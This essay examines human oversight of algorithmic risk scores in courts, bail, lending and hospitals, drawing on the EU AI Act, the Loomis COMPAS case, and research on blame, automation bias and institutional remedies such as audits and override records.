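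Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to override or stop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 for uses that, according to the National Law Review, include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it starts on August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

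In the United States, the leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report to the judge included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

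Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. It upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include the score must carry written warnings, for example that it identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.

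### The person who takes the blame

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. First, people can't do the checking the policies require. The experiments on automation bias support this, and Green notes in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that reviewers also have many cases and a tight schedule. Second, the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, so agencies adopt them without fixing their problems. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

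The Loomis ruling, which Green criticizes, shows how the second flaw can arise. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS, including the lack of a study validating it on Wisconsin's population. The court still allowed judges to use the scores, partly because it expected them to exercise discretion in each case.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails even if she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person similarly protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame. Suppose a hospital nurse gets an automated alert every two minutes throughout an eight-hour shift and dismisses one that was correct. An inquiry can easily identify her mistake, but her managers chose the alarm threshold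 and the number of staff.

Green's first point is weaker where reviewers have their own access to the facts, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did. His second point can still hold there, because even a reviewer who catches many errors may take the blame for those she had no realistic chance of catching.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" often gives false reassurance. They note that GDPR protections limited to "solely" automated decisions may not cover systems with even slight human involvement. The SCHUFA ruling narrows this gap, but somebody still has to show that the human decision-maker nearly always follows the score.

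### Why reasons matter even if accuracy does not improve

A defender of human decision-makers can accept much of Green's evidence and still value requiring them to give reasons. In Wisconsin, a judge misuses her discretion if she imposes a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". Explaining a sentence may not make it more accurate, but it gives the defendant something to challenge. Loomis could appeal over the use of the score because the judge had mentioned it at sentencing.

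The court's opinion describes an earlier case in which a man named Harris claimed that a judge had punished him for being a stay-at-home father. The higher court examined the judge's explanation and the record, and found that Harris was not his daughter's main caregiver and that the judge's criticism had nothing to do with his gender. Harris lost, but he got an answer to his complaint, which a prediction formula might not have given him even if it were more accurate than the judge.

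However, a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. When Loomis challenged his sentence, the judge said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. Nobody can check whether this is true. The requirement to give independent reasons doesn't solve the problem, because a judge who relied entirely on a score could usually still point to the crime and the defendant's record.

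The duty to give reasons also doesn't always require a person to make the prediction or be able to override it. A defendant can see from Kentucky's points form exactly why he is rated high risk, for example because a pending case added seven points. Loomis could not see this for his COMPAS score because the weights were secret. But the form doesn't explain why 14 points counts as high risk or why people are jailed at that level, so the officials who made those choices have to justify them. The value of reasons is therefore an argument against secret algorithms as well as for human decision-makers.

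### How fear of blame changes decisions

Blame could make people more careful, but in bail decisions it falls mainly on releases that go badly, because nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble.

The formula for the threshold can include this pressure. As before, F is the harm of jailing someone needlessly and M is the harm of releasing someone who then commits a crime. If B is the weight the judge gives to being blamed for such a release, she will jail a defendant when his risk is above

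F / (F + M + B)

Suppose F is 1 and M is 2. Without fear of blame, her threshold is 33 percent. If B is 2, it falls to 20 percent, so she jails a defendant with a 22 percent risk. If an official recommendation to release him halves the blame, B falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 25 percent, so she releases him even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

Albright tested whether recommendations have this effect, using Kentucky's 2011 law recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Just before the law, 90 percent of cases were in those two groups, according to McKay, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of them. The scoring hadn't changed, so if judges used the algorithm only to learn about risk, the new recommendation should have had no effect.

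After the law, lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 percent. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, so the recommendation caused only part of the increase. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. Albright compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it and, after adjusting for the remaining cases, found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. If judges had been releasing 30 of every 100 such defendants without money bail, they would release 39 to 42 with the recommendation.

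Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors. The judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so they would have learned little from the risk level.

Albright attributes this to judges expecting the legislature to take some of the blame if a release went badly. The study measured decisions, not fear of blame, and judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's authority. If Albright is right, though, some of the blame moved to the people who could change the policy. This improves accountability only if they accept that blame. The legislature can still say that the judge made the final decision, and the judge can say that she followed the recommendation.

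In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions brought no clear gain in safety. The timing suggests that these judges were protecting themselves from criticism.

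In Kentucky, official advice seems to have made judges more willing to release people, while in the election study, public scrutiny made judges more willing to follow advice to detain. In both cases, the judges' exposure to blame probably affected who went to jail, which is a reason not to treat blaming judges for individual outcomes as a way to improve their judgment.

### Remedies that don't need a person in every case

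Green proposes replacing reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process. This puts the burden on people who can still reject or redesign the system, but approval before use can't reveal problems that appear later.

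Auditors can find those problems if they have access to the right data. The 2026 EU regulation lets the European Commission's AI Office enter the premises of companies it supervises, copy their records, question their staff and fine them for breaking the rules. The office must also publish its decisions on violations. Auditors can find an error that affects thousands of people, such as using medical costs as a proxy for illness, but those people won't necessarily get new decisions.

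An appeal is more useful to an individual, provided that the person hearing it can see the reasons for the decision and has the authority to change it. But people who don't understand a decision or can't afford help may never appeal.

Liability can make the organization that uses an algorithm pay for mistakes, and that organization can change its threshold, hire more reviewers or stop using the algorithm. The EU proposed new rules on liability for AI but withdrew them. According to Wilson and colleagues, the draft excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop". Liability could also repeat the problem of one-sided blame. A county that had to pay victims of crimes by released defendants, but not people it had jailed needlessly, would have a reason to set its threshold too low.

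Published override records would show whether human discretion exists in practice. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with risk scores in about 10 percent of cases. If each case had a 10 percent chance of an override, an officer would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of making none in 50 cases, so an officer who made none may not be exercising the judgment the department relies on. The override rate can't show whether the overrides were correct, and a published target might lead staff to override scores just to meet it.

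### What an earlier judgment adds to the record

Override records don't show whether a person followed an algorithm or independently agreed with it. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, and its loan officers recorded their own decisions before seeing the scores. If they had wanted to lend to 300 applicants, the scores would appear to have changed at least 280 decisions. If they had wanted to lend to only 25, the scores might have changed very few. Records of these initial decisions could help a court decide whether a lender draws strongly on a score.

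If Loomis's judge had written down a provisional sentence and the reasons for it before opening the COMPAS report, a higher court could have checked the judge's claim more easily by comparing that sentence with the final one. Similar records from many judges would show auditors how often scores led to longer or shorter sentences.

An earlier judgment can also protect an employee from unfair blame. If a nurse records that a patient looks dangerously ill, but hospital policy requires her to follow an algorithm that rates him low risk, the record shows that she noticed the danger. Investigators can then focus on the managers who made the policy.

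The same record could be used against her if she was wrong, which might lead her to write "high risk" for almost everyone. An employer could reduce this incentive by assessing people on many forecasts, including their false alarms, and not disciplining them for an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong. It could also publish totals for each department without naming staff. In court, though, a judge may have to show the defendant any earlier estimate that influences the sentence, because he has a right to challenge the information used against him.
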